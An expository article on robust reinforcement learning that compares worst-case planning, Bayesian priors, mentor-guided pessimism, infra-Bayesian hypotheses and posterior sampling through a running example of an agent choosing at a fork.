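# Misleading Priors and Misspecified Transition Models in Robust Reinforcement Learning

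## Transition models, worst-case planning and how a model can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Many such agents plan with a transition model, a table or fitted function that gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. These probabilities are also called the dynamics. Nilim and El Ghaoui observe in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that the best plan is often very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which in most practical problems must be estimated from limited data. In robust reinforcement learning, the agent therefore keeps a set of models that it cannot rule out and picks the plan whose worst-case performance across those models is best.

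This caution can cause problems when the agent also has to learn. An agent that avoids actions it believes are dangerous collects no data about them, so it can keep avoiding them long after that belief has stopped being reasonable. The agent may also start with beliefs that lead it away from the true model, or the true model may not be among those it can consider. Researchers disagree about how an agent should plan and learn in each of these cases. A few definitions and a small example make the disagreement easier to follow.

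### The decision problem

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each transition, a starting distribution and the transition probabilities. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

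An agent stands at a fork in a path. Going left always gives a reward of 0.5. Going right leads to a goal with a reward of 1 with probability p, and otherwise to a pit with a reward of 0. The trip then ends and the agent returns to the fork. The true p is 0.8. The agent knows everything about this world except p, so a transition model here is just a value for p between 0 and 1.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the average total reward it brings, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. Trips at the fork are short enough that we can ignore discounting. Always going left has a value of 0.5 per trip and always going right has a value of 0.8, so the best policy is to go right. Grand-Clément analyzes a closely related problem, with a good state and a bad state in place of the goal and the pit, where the best action also changes as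 p crosses one half. An agent that believes p is 0.55 is badly wrong but still goes right, while an agent that believes p is 0.45 is only a little more wrong but goes left and loses an average of 0.3 per trip.

That loss is called regret, which *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes as the performance an agent loses by having to learn, compared with following the best policy from the outset. A hundred trips to the left add up to 30 units of regret. A trip to the right adds none, even if it ends in the pit, because regret compares average values and going right had the higher average.

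### What the agent holds in place of the truth

There are two common ways to represent uncertainty about p. One is a prior, a probability distribution over models that is fixed before the data arrive. Bayes' rule updates the prior to a posterior as data come in. The Beta distribution is a convenient prior for a quantity like p. Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b), and each arrival at the goal adds one to a, while each fall into the pit adds one to b. An agent that starts from the flat prior Beta(1, 1) and reaches the goal on its first trip to the right moves to Beta(2, 1), with mean 2/3.

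The alternative is an uncertainty set, a list of models that the agent treats as possible without saying how probable each one is. Economists call this lack of known probabilities Knightian uncertainty. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) calls it ambiguity and uses "uncertainty" only when the probabilities are known. At the fork, an uncertainty set is typically an interval of values for p.

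With more than two possible next states, the set can take several natural shapes. One option is to give each transition probability its own interval. Nilim and El Ghaoui argue against intervals, which they say can represent statistical error very poorly and lead to very conservative policies. Another option is a total-variation ball, which contains every distribution within a distance ρ of a central estimate, where the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Suppose three next states are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and the estimate gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The expected value is 0.75. The worst distribution in a ball of radius 0.1 moves 0.1 of probability from the best state to the worst, which lowers the expected value to 0.65. At the fork the two shapes are the same, so a total-variation ball of radius 0.3 around an estimate of 0.6 is the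 interval from 0.3 to 0.9.

Iyengar, like Nilim and El Ghaoui, prefers sets derived statistically using relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution diverges from another. Iyengar's version includes every distribution whose relative entropy from the observed frequencies is below a threshold, which is inversely proportional to the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. In the fork example, if six of ten trips to the right reach the goal, the range for p at 95 per cent confidence is about 0.29 to 0.88, though this is rough because the formula is a large-sample approximation. If 800 of 1,000 trips reached the goal, the range would narrow to about 0.78 to 0.82.

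So far, the uncertainty set has represented the agent's ignorance, so it should shrink as data accumulates. Some papers instead use the same mathematics to represent possible changes in the environment. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent that trains in one environment and will later work in another. Its set is a ball around the true training dynamics, and the radius is the limit on how far the later environment may depart from them. Training data helps the agent estimate the centre of the ball but does not reduce the radius. Whether an agent should become less cautious as it learns therefore depends on whether its caution is meant to cover ignorance or a change of environment, a distinction that much discussion of "robustness" overlooks.

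### The ordinary and the robust Bellman equation

In a problem with many steps, the worth of an action depends on the worth of the states it may lead to, which depends on later actions in turn. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, sorts this out by recursion. Here it is with its robust counterpart, where V(s) is the value of being in state s under the best policy, r is the reward and 𝒰(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions that the agent considers possible after action a in state s:

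$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{ordinary:}\quad V(s) &= \max_{a}\ \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,\bigr] \\[4pt]
\text{robust:}\quad V(s) &= \max_{a}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\bigl[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,\bigr]
\end{aligned}
$$

Under the ordinary equation, the agent takes the action in each state with the best average of immediate reward plus discounted future value. An agent practises certainty equivalence when it uses its best estimate for P and treats it as exact. Under the robust equation, the agent scores each action by its average under the least favourable distribution in the set before comparing the actions. At the fork, the ordinary equation reduces to the larger of 0.5 and p, and the robust one to the larger of 0.5 and the smallest p in the set.

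The same method solves both equations. It starts from any guess at the values and repeatedly applies the right-hand side, which multiplies the largest error by at most γ each time. Iyengar proves this for the robust case, and Nilim and El Ghaoui show that the inner minimisation adds almost no computing time for their relative-entropy sets. Iyengar also notes that the results still hold with a maximum in place of the minimum. The equation then gives an optimistic value, the highest the agent could achieve under any model in the set.

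### Rectangularity

The robust equation works out the worst case separately for each state and action, so it is guaranteed to give the right answer only if those worst cases can be chosen independently. Iyengar calls this condition rectangularity, a term he takes from the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. He explains it as a game in which the agent commits to a policy, and an adversary who has seen the policy chooses the transition probabilities that hurt the agent most. Rectangularity means that the adversary's choice at one state and action doesn't limit its choices anywhere else. One of Iyengar's criticisms of an early report by Nilim and El Ghaoui was that they used the equation without showing that it computes the worst-case value.

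His own counterexample is an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, blue or green in an unknown mix. The agent first hears whether a drawn ball is green, and later sees its colour. If we add a ticket that pays 1 when the ball is red, the ticket is worth 1/3 for every possible mix. Its rectangular worst-case value is only 1/9, because the adversary may use a different urn at each stage. For the announcement it can use an urn with no blue balls, so that the ball is not green with probability 1/3. For the final colour it can use an urn with no green balls, so that a ball that is not green is red with probability 1/3. No single urn fits both choices, so the agent is guarding against a case that its own information rules out.

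Researchers accept this drawback of rectangularity mostly because the general problem is intractable. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) recalls that finding the best worst-case policy is strongly NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, even convex ones. An efficient general method is therefore unlikely to exist. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) discusses weaker forms of the condition that still permit a recursion. One is s-rectangularity, which lets the adversary's choices for different actions in one state depend on each other but keeps different states separate. Rectangularity has no drawback in the fork, because only one state and action are uncertain there.

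Rectangularity also applies over time, which matters more for learning. If the agent can return to a state, a rectangular adversary may choose a new distribution on every visit, whereas in many applications the true probabilities are fixed and merely unknown. Nilim and El Ghaoui acknowledge that they fit their sets as if the dynamics were fixed and then plan as if they could vary, because the game with fixed dynamics seems hard to solve. Iyengar shows that the value of a stationary policy, one that treats a state the same way on every visit, is the same in both cases. This is reassuring for planning, but a learning agent's policy is not stationary, since what it does at the fork on the hundredth trip depends on the ninety-nine before it. Iyengar remarks that the best policy against fixed but unknown dynamics is generally not stationary either. The question does not arise in Nilim and El Ghaoui's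 set-up, where the action may depend on the state and the time but not on past transitions. The robust Bellman equation therefore gives a way to plan with a given set, but not a way to choose actions that would improve the set.

### Three errors at one fork

With p truly at 0.8, here are three agents, each wrong in its own way.

One agent has an uncertainty set that runs from 0.3 to 0.9. The set contains the true value, and it is about the range a statistician would report after the ten slightly unlucky trips described above. But it is too wide to determine whether the agent should go right, because going right is the better choice under some models in the set and the worse choice under others.

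Another agent has the prior Beta(1, 9), with mean 0.1. This prior does not exclude the truth either, since every value of p strictly between 0 and 1 has positive density. It is misleading, however, because it makes the truth very improbable. The prior probability that p exceeds one half is 1 in 512, and the probability that it exceeds 0.8 is about one in two million. Enough evidence would lead the agent to the truth, but its initial beliefs give it strong reasons not to look for that evidence.

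The last agent considers only values of p from 0.3 to 0.45. Its model class is misspecified because it excludes the true value, 0.8. This violates the assumption, usually called realizability, that the true model is among the agent's candidates. The class is misspecified whether the agent treats the range as an uncertainty set or spreads a prior over it. In real problems, the cause is more often a state description that leaves something out, and rarely an interval in the wrong place. If the odds on the right-hand path depend on the weather and the agent cannot represent weather, the Markov assumption fails and no single value of p is correct.

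The three cases differ in what each agent would learn from a long, accurate log of somebody else's trips to the right. The agent with the wide interval would narrow it towards 0.8, and the agent with the misleading prior would also approach 0.8, but more slowly. The agent with the misspecified class could get no closer to the truth than 0.45, however long the log, because its class contains no closer value.

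In practice, a misleading prior can also affect a robust agent. Nilim and El Ghaoui describe a way to build prior information into a robust set, in which the prior in effect adds imaginary observations to the real ones. A set built this way from a Beta(1, 9) prior reflects eight imaginary falls into the pit before the agent has taken a step. The meaning of "model misspecification" also varies. Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, use the term for an agent that trains on a simulator reasonably close to the real environment, and they draw a region around the simulator's probabilities to cover the gap. If that region includes the real environment, the agent has an imperfect centre but a sound set, like the agent with the wide interval and unlike the one whose class lacks the truth.

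### Data that depend on the agent's choices

An agent at the fork has no log of somebody else's trips, so it must get its data by acting. A trip to the right yields one observation of whether the path leads to the goal or the pit, while a trip to the left yields 0.5 and no information about p. After a thousand trips to the left, Beta(1, 9) and the interval from 0.3 to 0.9 are both unchanged. This holds for any agent that goes left, whatever its reason.

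Lu and colleagues compare three sources of data. With a generative model, the learner can choose any state and action and receive a sample of what follows. With a fixed dataset, the learner uses what somebody else recorded, and the outcome depends on coverage, meaning how well the records represent the states and actions that matter for the policy under consideration. With interactive collection, the learner has only its own trajectories in the training environment and does not control which situations they contain. They point out that earlier theory of robust learning mostly assumed one of the first two sources, which do not require exploration.

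Longer problems make this worse, because actions determine where the agent ends up as well as what it sees on the way. If another fork lay beyond the goal, an agent that always went left would know nothing about that fork either. Lu and colleagues add a harder case, which they call support shift, in which the environment where the agent will be deployed may reach states that the training environment never or almost never reaches. No amount of exploration during training can collect data on a state that the training environment cannot reach. A total-variation ball can include models that reach these states, because it allows probability to move onto states to which the estimate assigns zero probability. Iyengar's relative-entropy set excludes such models because the divergence becomes infinite.

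The source of the data also changes how performance is measured. An agent with a fixed dataset is judged only on the policy it finally produces. For an agent that learns by acting, mistakes made during learning count too, and regret measures their total. Lu and colleagues use a robust version of regret, which adds up the shortfall in worst-case value but ignores the shortfall in the value the agent actually obtains. A policy can therefore have no robust regret and still lose reward in every episode in the real environment. If those episodes also teach the agent nothing, it may hold a false belief that its experience never contradicts, which economists call a self-confirming belief.

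### Four views

Advocates of robust planning want the agent to choose the policy with the best worst-case value over all the models it cannot rule out. This guarantees a minimum value as long as the true model is among them. Bayesians want the agent to weigh the models by a prior, update on what it observes and act on the posterior. In posterior sampling, for instance, the agent draws one model at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true until the next draw. Proponents of optimistic exploration want the agent to act on the most favourable model that is still plausible, because it will then either collect the reward or discover that the model was wrong. Others doubt that the agent should aim to learn the true dynamics, and would have it learn whichever model leads to good decisions, even if that model is inaccurate.

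## The case for planning against the worst plausible model

A robust planner gives up some average reward in exchange for a lower bound on its policy's expected return. It knows this bound before it acts, and the bound holds as long as the uncertainty set contains the true transition model. A planner that trusts its best estimate of the model can also predict its return, but that prediction tends to be systematically too high.

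### The guarantee

Let J(π, P) be the value of policy π under transition model P, let P* be the true model, and let 𝒰 be an uncertainty set that the agent computes from data. Suppose that 𝒰 contains P* with probability at least 1 − δ, where the chance comes from which data the agent happened to receive. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

$$
\min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi, P) \;\le\; J(\pi, P^{*}).
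$$

Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, give this as the standard reason for robust planning. The inequality holds whenever 𝒰 contains P*, because the minimum is then taken over a set that includes the true model and cannot exceed that model's value. Since 𝒰 contains P* with probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality holds with at least that probability.

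The inequality is guaranteed only when 𝒰 contains P*. Otherwise, it may still hold by luck. The agent at the fork that considers only values of p from 0.3 to 0.45 computes a worst-case value of 0.3 for going right, which is a valid lower bound if the true p is 0.8 but not if it is 0.1.

Whether 𝒰 contains P* does not depend on π, so the bound covers all policies at once, including the one the agent picks after studying the data. Best estimates lack this protection. Suppose the fork had twenty paths on the right, each with a true p of 0.4, and the agent had tried each one three times. On at least one path, it would almost certainly have reached the goal at least twice. A certainty-equivalent agent values that path at 2/3 or more, prefers it to the safe 0.5 on the left, and then earns 0.4 on average. Its estimates were unbiased, but it chose the path with the largest upward error. A robust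 agent that wants to cover all twenty true values with 95 per cent confidence must value even a path that succeeded on all three trips at only about 0.14, so it goes left.

A second inequality limits what this caution costs. Let π* be the best policy under the true model and π̂ the robust choice. If 𝒰 contains P*, the true value of π̂ is at least its worst-case value, which is at least the worst-case value of π*, because π̂ has the highest worst-case value of all. Therefore

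$$
J(\pi^{*}, P^{*}) - J(\hat{\pi}, P^{*}) \;\le\; J(\pi^{*}, P^{*}) - \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi^{*}, P).
$$

The agent loses at most the amount by which the worst model in its set undervalues the best policy. With the interval from 0.3 to 0.9 and a true p of 0.8, the limit is 0.5 per trip and the actual loss is 0.3. This limit depends only on how well the data cover the best policy. The agent can know almost nothing about other policies without raising the limit, because uncertainty only lowers their worst-case values.

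### Pessimism when the data are fixed

Pessimism is easiest to defend in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent must learn a policy from a fixed dataset. Avoiding unfamiliar actions normally prevents an agent from learning about them, but an offline agent cannot collect new data in any case.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) presents one of the best-known methods of this kind. It addresses model exploitation, in which a planner steers towards regions where a learned model is wrongly favourable. The method first fits a transition model to the data. It then labels each state-action pair "known" if it can guarantee that the model's next-state distribution is within total-variation distance α of the true one, and "unknown" otherwise. It builds a modified decision problem in which any unknown pair leads to an extra state, HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives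 a reward of −κ at every step. Finally, it plans in this modified problem with any ordinary planning algorithm.

If κ equals the largest possible reward or penalty R, HALT is as bad as anything that could happen. MOReL is then close to a robust planner with a crude uncertainty set, which trusts the learned model on known pairs and allows any outcome at all on unknown ones. Kidambi and colleagues prove a matching guarantee. For every policy, the value in the modified problem exceeds the true value by at most

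$$
\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\, D_{TV}(\rho_0, \hat{\rho}_0) \;+\; \frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha ,
$$

where the first term measures the error in the estimated distribution of starting states. The second term is demanding. With γ at 0.99, values range from −100R to 100R and the term is 19,800αR, so the bound is uninformative unless α is well below 0.01.

Both terms vanish as the dataset grows. The remaining loss is at most 2R/(1 − γ) times the average of γ^T, where T is the time at which the best policy first takes an unknown action. If that happens after 500 steps, the limit is about 1.3R, which is small on a scale of 200R. If it happens after ten steps, the limit is about 181R, which guarantees almost nothing. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no offline method can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. In their experiments on simulated robots, MOReL had the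 best results in 12 of 20 combinations of task and dataset, against 5 for the best earlier algorithm.

The experiments did not use the detector in the theorem, because nobody can measure the distance to an unknown true model. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the practical version, which trains an ensemble of models and marks a pair as unknown when the largest distance between two of their predictions passes a threshold. This is a sensible substitute, but the proof requires the model to be close to the truth on known pairs, and agreement within the ensemble does not guarantee that. If none of the models can represent the weather, they may all predict the same wrong odds for the right-hand path, and the method will treat that path as known.

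Recent papers still draw on this design. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats MOReL as the canonical method for penalising a model outside its data, and *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a variant that ends the episode with zero reward instead of a penalty. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that MOPO, a closely related method, subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows with uncertainty. The agent can therefore cross an uncertain region if enough reward lies beyond it.

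These methods protect against uncertainty about the environment that produced the data, but not against a later change of environment. In *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023) take the worst case over both the models that the data have not ruled out and the permitted changes to each model. The gap in worst-case value between their policy and the best robust policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n recorded trajectories, if the data cover what the best robust policy would encounter in the original and changed environments. They still assume that the model class contains the training dynamics, although the changed dynamics may lie outside it. In *A Unified Principle of Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, Wang, Sun and Zou (2024) obtain similar guarantees with a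 single set of models, sized to cover both uncertainty about the original environment and later changes to it.

There is also some experimental support for guarding against change. In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) trained simulated walkers and cart-poles to maximise reward while respecting limits such as a maximum joint speed. They then altered the bodies, for instance by lengthening a thigh or adding mass to a pole. Across six tasks, agents trained against the worst case coped better with the alterations than agents that were not.

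### Fixing on one bad model

Guo and colleagues accept the guarantee but object to the policies that robust planning produces. A robust planner scores each policy only by its return under the worst model for that policy. Suppose policy A earns 0.51 under either of two models, while policy B earns 0.50 under one and 1 under the other. The robust planner picks A however improbable B's worst model is, gaining 0.01 under that model and giving up 0.49 under the other.

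They also argue that the way the set is built can make the planner too cautious. A planner usually fixes 𝒰 before it chooses a policy, with just enough models to reach the desired confidence of 1 − δ. But the chosen policy may also do better than its worst case under many models outside 𝒰. Adding those models would change neither the policy nor its worst case, so the planner's real level of confidence is higher than 1 − δ.

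Guo and colleagues propose keeping a probability distribution over transition models and sampling from it pessimistically. Each time the agent considers an action, the method draws N candidate next-state distributions from this belief, ranks them by the future value they lead to, and continues with the k-th worst. In most of their experiments, the agent planned for the second worst of ten draws (N = 10, k = 2). They prove that this is equivalent to ordinary planning with a reweighted belief, which they call the pessimism-modulated dynamics belief. The extra weight peaks at the (k − 1)/(N − 1) quantile, which is 1/9 in those experiments, and falls smoothly on both sides. Setting N and k to 1 gives ordinary planning with the original belief. As N grows with k in fixed proportion, the method approaches a robust planner that uses a single model.

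On 18 standard datasets for three simulated bodies, Guo and colleagues' method averaged 88.2, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. MOReL averaged 65.1, though they took that figure from an earlier paper rather than rerunning MOReL. The strongest rival, which does not learn a transition model, averaged 85.2 with settings tuned to each task, while their method used the same settings throughout.

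That is good evidence that a strict worst case sacrifices performance on these tasks, but it doesn't show that the softer criterion is safe. On one dataset for a hopping robot, the method's pessimistic score was 105.2 with k at 2, just below the 106.8 that the policy actually earned. With k at 3, the pessimistic score rose to 106.6 but the actual score fell to 90.8, so the supposed lower bound was too high. On a walking robot, by contrast, raising k to 3 improved the actual score from 94.2 to 105.1. The right amount of pessimism therefore varied from task to task, and an agent with only a fixed dataset cannot run trials to find it. The method also depends on the initial belief, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident belief can still lead to risky behaviour.

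### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020) argue in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that the robust planning methods of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui also face a problem before planning begins. These methods assume that the transition probabilities are known to within some tolerance in every state. To learn such a model from experience, an agent would have to explore everywhere, including every failure state that the robust policy is supposed to avoid.

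The objection is decisive against a set with the same small radius everywhere. It is weaker against sets that widen where data are scarce, like Iyengar's relative-entropy sets or MOReL's unknown region, because the planner can avoid what it has not seen. But those sets need a list of states that the agent revisits. In a complex environment, an agent hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice, so nearly everything it could do is new.

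Cohen and Hutter therefore drop the Markov assumption. Their agent has a countable class of world-models, each of which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward based on the complete history so far. The agent has one prior over these models and another over the policies its mentor might be following. The mentor is a human or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent does the following:

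1. It ranks the world-models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a chosen fraction β, such as 0.95.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value among the models it has kept. Call this value Y.
3. It draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random from its posteriors, and computes the value X of that mentor policy in that world.
4. If X exceeds Y by more than a random positive margin, or if Y is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise, the agent follows its own pessimistic policy.

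At the fork, suppose the agent assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02 to values of p of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.8. With β at 0.95, it keeps only the first two, so its set excludes the true value, 0.8. Going right is worth 0.1 in the worst case, so Y is 0.5, the value of going left. The agent consults the mentor only if it draws the model with p at 0.8 and a mentor policy that goes right, and the random margin is below 0.3. If it thinks the mentor is equally likely to go either way, and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, this happens about once in 670 trips. If the mentor then goes right and reaches the goal, the probability of the true model rises to about 0.065, and the next consultation comes about six times sooner.

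Cohen and Hutter prove that if the true world and the true mentor are both in the agent's classes, then in the long run the value of the agent's own policy is at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability of consulting the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also surpass its mentor. In one of their examples, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives a reward of 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however high β is.

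Their main result concerns safety. Take any event E that has never happened, such as some catastrophe that the designers can't define. With high probability, the agent will never be the one to cause E for the first time. The proof gives the true model μ a twin, μ_E, which is identical until E happens and pays zero reward ever after. Until E happens, the data cannot tell the twins apart, so their posterior probabilities stay in the same ratio, c_E. If β is high enough, the agent's set includes the twin, and causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then prefers any action with a positive worst-case value, and if there is none, it calls the mentor. The probability that this protection lasts for the agent's whole lifetime is at least

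$$
1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},
$$

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the true model. A misleading prior weakens the guarantee directly. If the true model has a prior probability of 0.01 and its twin a tenth of that, an agent needs a β of 0.99995 for 95 per cent protection. Cohen and Hutter suggest a period of mentor-led actions at the start, which could raise the weight of the true model before the agent takes over.

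The theorem requires a model class that contains a twin for every event of concern, and such a rich class makes the agent impossible to compute in practice. The theorem also doesn't protect against a catastrophe that the mentor causes. Because it applies to all unprecedented events, including good ones, the agent will probably not be the first to cause a great improvement either. The performance results hold only in the limit. Cohen and Hutter note that finite regret bounds are impossible in general environments, because some contain traps from which no agent can recover.

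### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Every guarantee so far requires the agent's set or class to contain the truth, or something close to it. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) regard this as unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, since any exact description of that world would be far too large for the agent to handle. They work within infra-Bayesianism, where a hypothesis gives a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes for each action, rather than a single distribution. The hypothesis is true if the environment's behavior always matches some distribution in that set. The distribution can differ each time, and it can depend on the past or even be chosen adversarially.

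The agent that cannot represent weather might face a right-hand path that reaches the goal with a probability p of 0.9 when it is dry and 0.7 when it is wet. The hypotheses "p is always between 0.7 and 0.9" and "p is at least 0.6" are then both true, though some true hypotheses are more useful than others. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that can describe its own movements with fixed probabilities but can only put bounds on the probabilities of what people will do.

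To value an action under such a hypothesis, the agent uses the lower expectation, the smallest expected value among the distributions in the set:

$$
\underline{\mathbb{E}}_{\Psi}[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f].
$$

The lower expectation of going right is 0.7 under the first hypothesis and 0.6 under the second, so the agent goes right under either one. Within a single hypothesis, this is the same calculation a robust planner makes. But a robust planner has only one set of models, while an infra-Bayesian agent has many candidate sets and learns which of them fit.

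Updating a set of distributions takes more care than updating a single one. An example is the urn of 30 red balls and 60 blue or green ones, a version of a thought experiment that the economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Let q be the unknown proportion of green balls in the urn, from 0 to 2/3. A ticket pays 1 if the drawn ball is green. If it isn't green, the agent is told so and then chooses whether the ticket pays on red or on blue. Before the draw, a plan to choose blue has an expected payoff of q + (2/3 − q), which is 2/3 for every mix. A plan to choose red has an expected payoff of q + 1/3, which could be as low as 1/3, so a worst-case agent plans to choose blue. But once the agent learns that the ball isn't green, applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately gives red a probability of at least 1/3, while the probability of blue could be 0. The agent would then abandon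 its plan and switch to red.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, set out the rule that prevents this. Each member of the set is a pair (λμ, b), a probability distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b, and it values a return f at λ times the expectation of f under μ, plus b. After an observation L, the pair becomes

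$$
(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\longmapsto\; \bigl(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\mu((1-L)\,g)\bigr),
$$

where L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, and g is the return. The first part keeps only the branches that are still possible. The second adds to the offset what the agent would have earned on the branches that are now closed. A final rescaling makes the lower expectation of a constant 0 equal to 0, and of a constant 1 equal to 1.

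In the urn, the closed branch is green and contributes q. Choosing blue is again worth q + (2/3 − q) and choosing red is worth q + 1/3, so the agent keeps to its plan. With only one pair in the set, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues tested this on four simple two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two uncertain payoffs, and their agent's choices exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

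Aryal and colleagues also tested it on a bandit whose payoff probabilities could change at every step, within 0.3 to 0.7 for one arm and 0.4 to 0.8 for the other. The agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average payoff of at least 0.4. Some Bayesian agents did worse in their worst case, but they had been given priors concentrated on a single corner of the permitted range. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would have chosen the same arm, so the experiment illustrates the idea more than it tests it. The result of another experiment, with a hidden trap, depends on how wrong the Bayesian agent's prior is. The implementation handles only small problems in which the state does not change, and its regret still grows in proportion to time.

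Appel and Kosoy's theory does better on regret. They measure regret against a true hypothesis by comparing the agent's total reward with the highest expected reward per round that the agent could guarantee under that hypothesis, multiplied by the number of rounds. Their algorithm makes forecasts using a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits if the hypothesis is true and the forecasts fall outside the hypothesis's set, and one extra bettor profits if the forecasts of reward are too high. The market conserves total wealth, so no bettor can profit for long, which limits both kinds of error. The algorithm then picks actions at random, with probabilities that balance the reward it may lose against what it may learn about hypotheses that would allow a higher guarantee. It is therefore pessimistic within each hypothesis but still explores to learn which hypotheses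 are true.

For problems that run in T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of order H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T. The best earlier bound grew with T to the power 2/3. They assume finite numbers of states and actions, rewards that the agent can calculate from what it observes, and an expected total reward of at most 1 per episode in at least one environment that the hypothesis permits. Unlike Lu and colleagues, they do not assume that the agent trains at the centre of a ball of known radius. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve a comparable bound.

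This weakens realizability a great deal, but the guarantee is only as good as the strongest true hypothesis in the agent's class. For example, "anything can happen on the right" is always true, and an agent with no better hypothesis will go left forever and have no regret by this measure.

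## The case for a prior over models

Designers usually know something about what is likely to happen on the right. They may have data on similar paths, or know that most paths lead somewhere, and a prior lets the agent start from that knowledge. The spread of the posterior then measures how much the agent has yet to learn. Better information leads to better choices later, and the agent can count that benefit when it plans, so exploration needs no separate justification.

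Suppose the agent at the fork has the flat prior Beta(1, 1) and two trips left. Going left twice is worth 1. If it goes right first, it expects 0.5 from that trip. With probability 0.5 it reaches the goal, which raises its mean for p to 2/3, and it goes right again. Otherwise, its mean falls to 1/3 and it goes left for 0.5. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 1.08, so the agent should go right first. A robust planner that allows every p from 0 to 1 would go left both times.

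This calculation is an example of Bayes-optimal planning, which accounts for every posterior the agent might later hold. In *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, Osband and Van Roy (2017) describe such planning as intractable for all but the simplest toy problems and note that direct approximations can fail badly.

### Posterior sampling

William Thompson proposed a much cheaper approach in 1933, and Malcolm Strens brought it to reinforcement learning in 2000. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, study it in problems that run in episodes of fixed length. In each episode, the agent does the following:

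1. It draws one complete model of the environment from its current posterior.
2. It computes the optimal policy for that model, as if the model were true.
3. It follows that policy until the episode ends.
4. It updates the posterior with the transitions and rewards it has observed.

The agent solves only one known decision problem at a time. It keeps exploring because it follows each policy with the posterior probability that the policy is optimal. Suppose an agent with the flat prior has reached the goal once and fallen into the pit twice. Its posterior is Beta(2, 3), with mean 0.4. A certainty-equivalent agent would go left forever, although the true p is 0.8. Under Beta(2, 3), however, the probability that p exceeds one half is 5/16, so a posterior sampler still goes right on about 31 per cent of trips. Those trips produce data, so the draws gradually gather around 0.8 and the agent almost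 always goes right. If p were 0.2, draws above one half would become rare and the agent would gradually stop exploring.

Keeping the same sampled model for a whole episode matters in longer problems. RiverSwim, a standard test, has six states in a row and a current that flows left. Swimming left always works and leads to a small reward, while swimming right often fails but eventually leads to a much larger one. An agent that sampled a new model at every step might keep turning back before it reached the right end.

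### The regret bounds

Let P\* be the true model and π\* its best policy, as before, and let P_k be the model drawn in episode k and π_k the best policy for it. If the prior correctly describes how the true model came about, then P\* and P_k have the same distribution given the agent's data. Their best achievable values are therefore equal on average, and the expected regret in the episode is

$$
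\mathbb{E}\bigl[J(\pi^{*}, P^{*}) - J(\pi_k, P^{*})\bigr] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[J(\pi_k, P_k) - J(\pi_k, P^{*})\bigr].
$$

The left side involves π\*, which the agent doesn't know and may never have tried, while the right side involves only the policy the agent follows. The right side measures how much the drawn model overestimates the value of that policy, and following the policy produces the data that correct the error.

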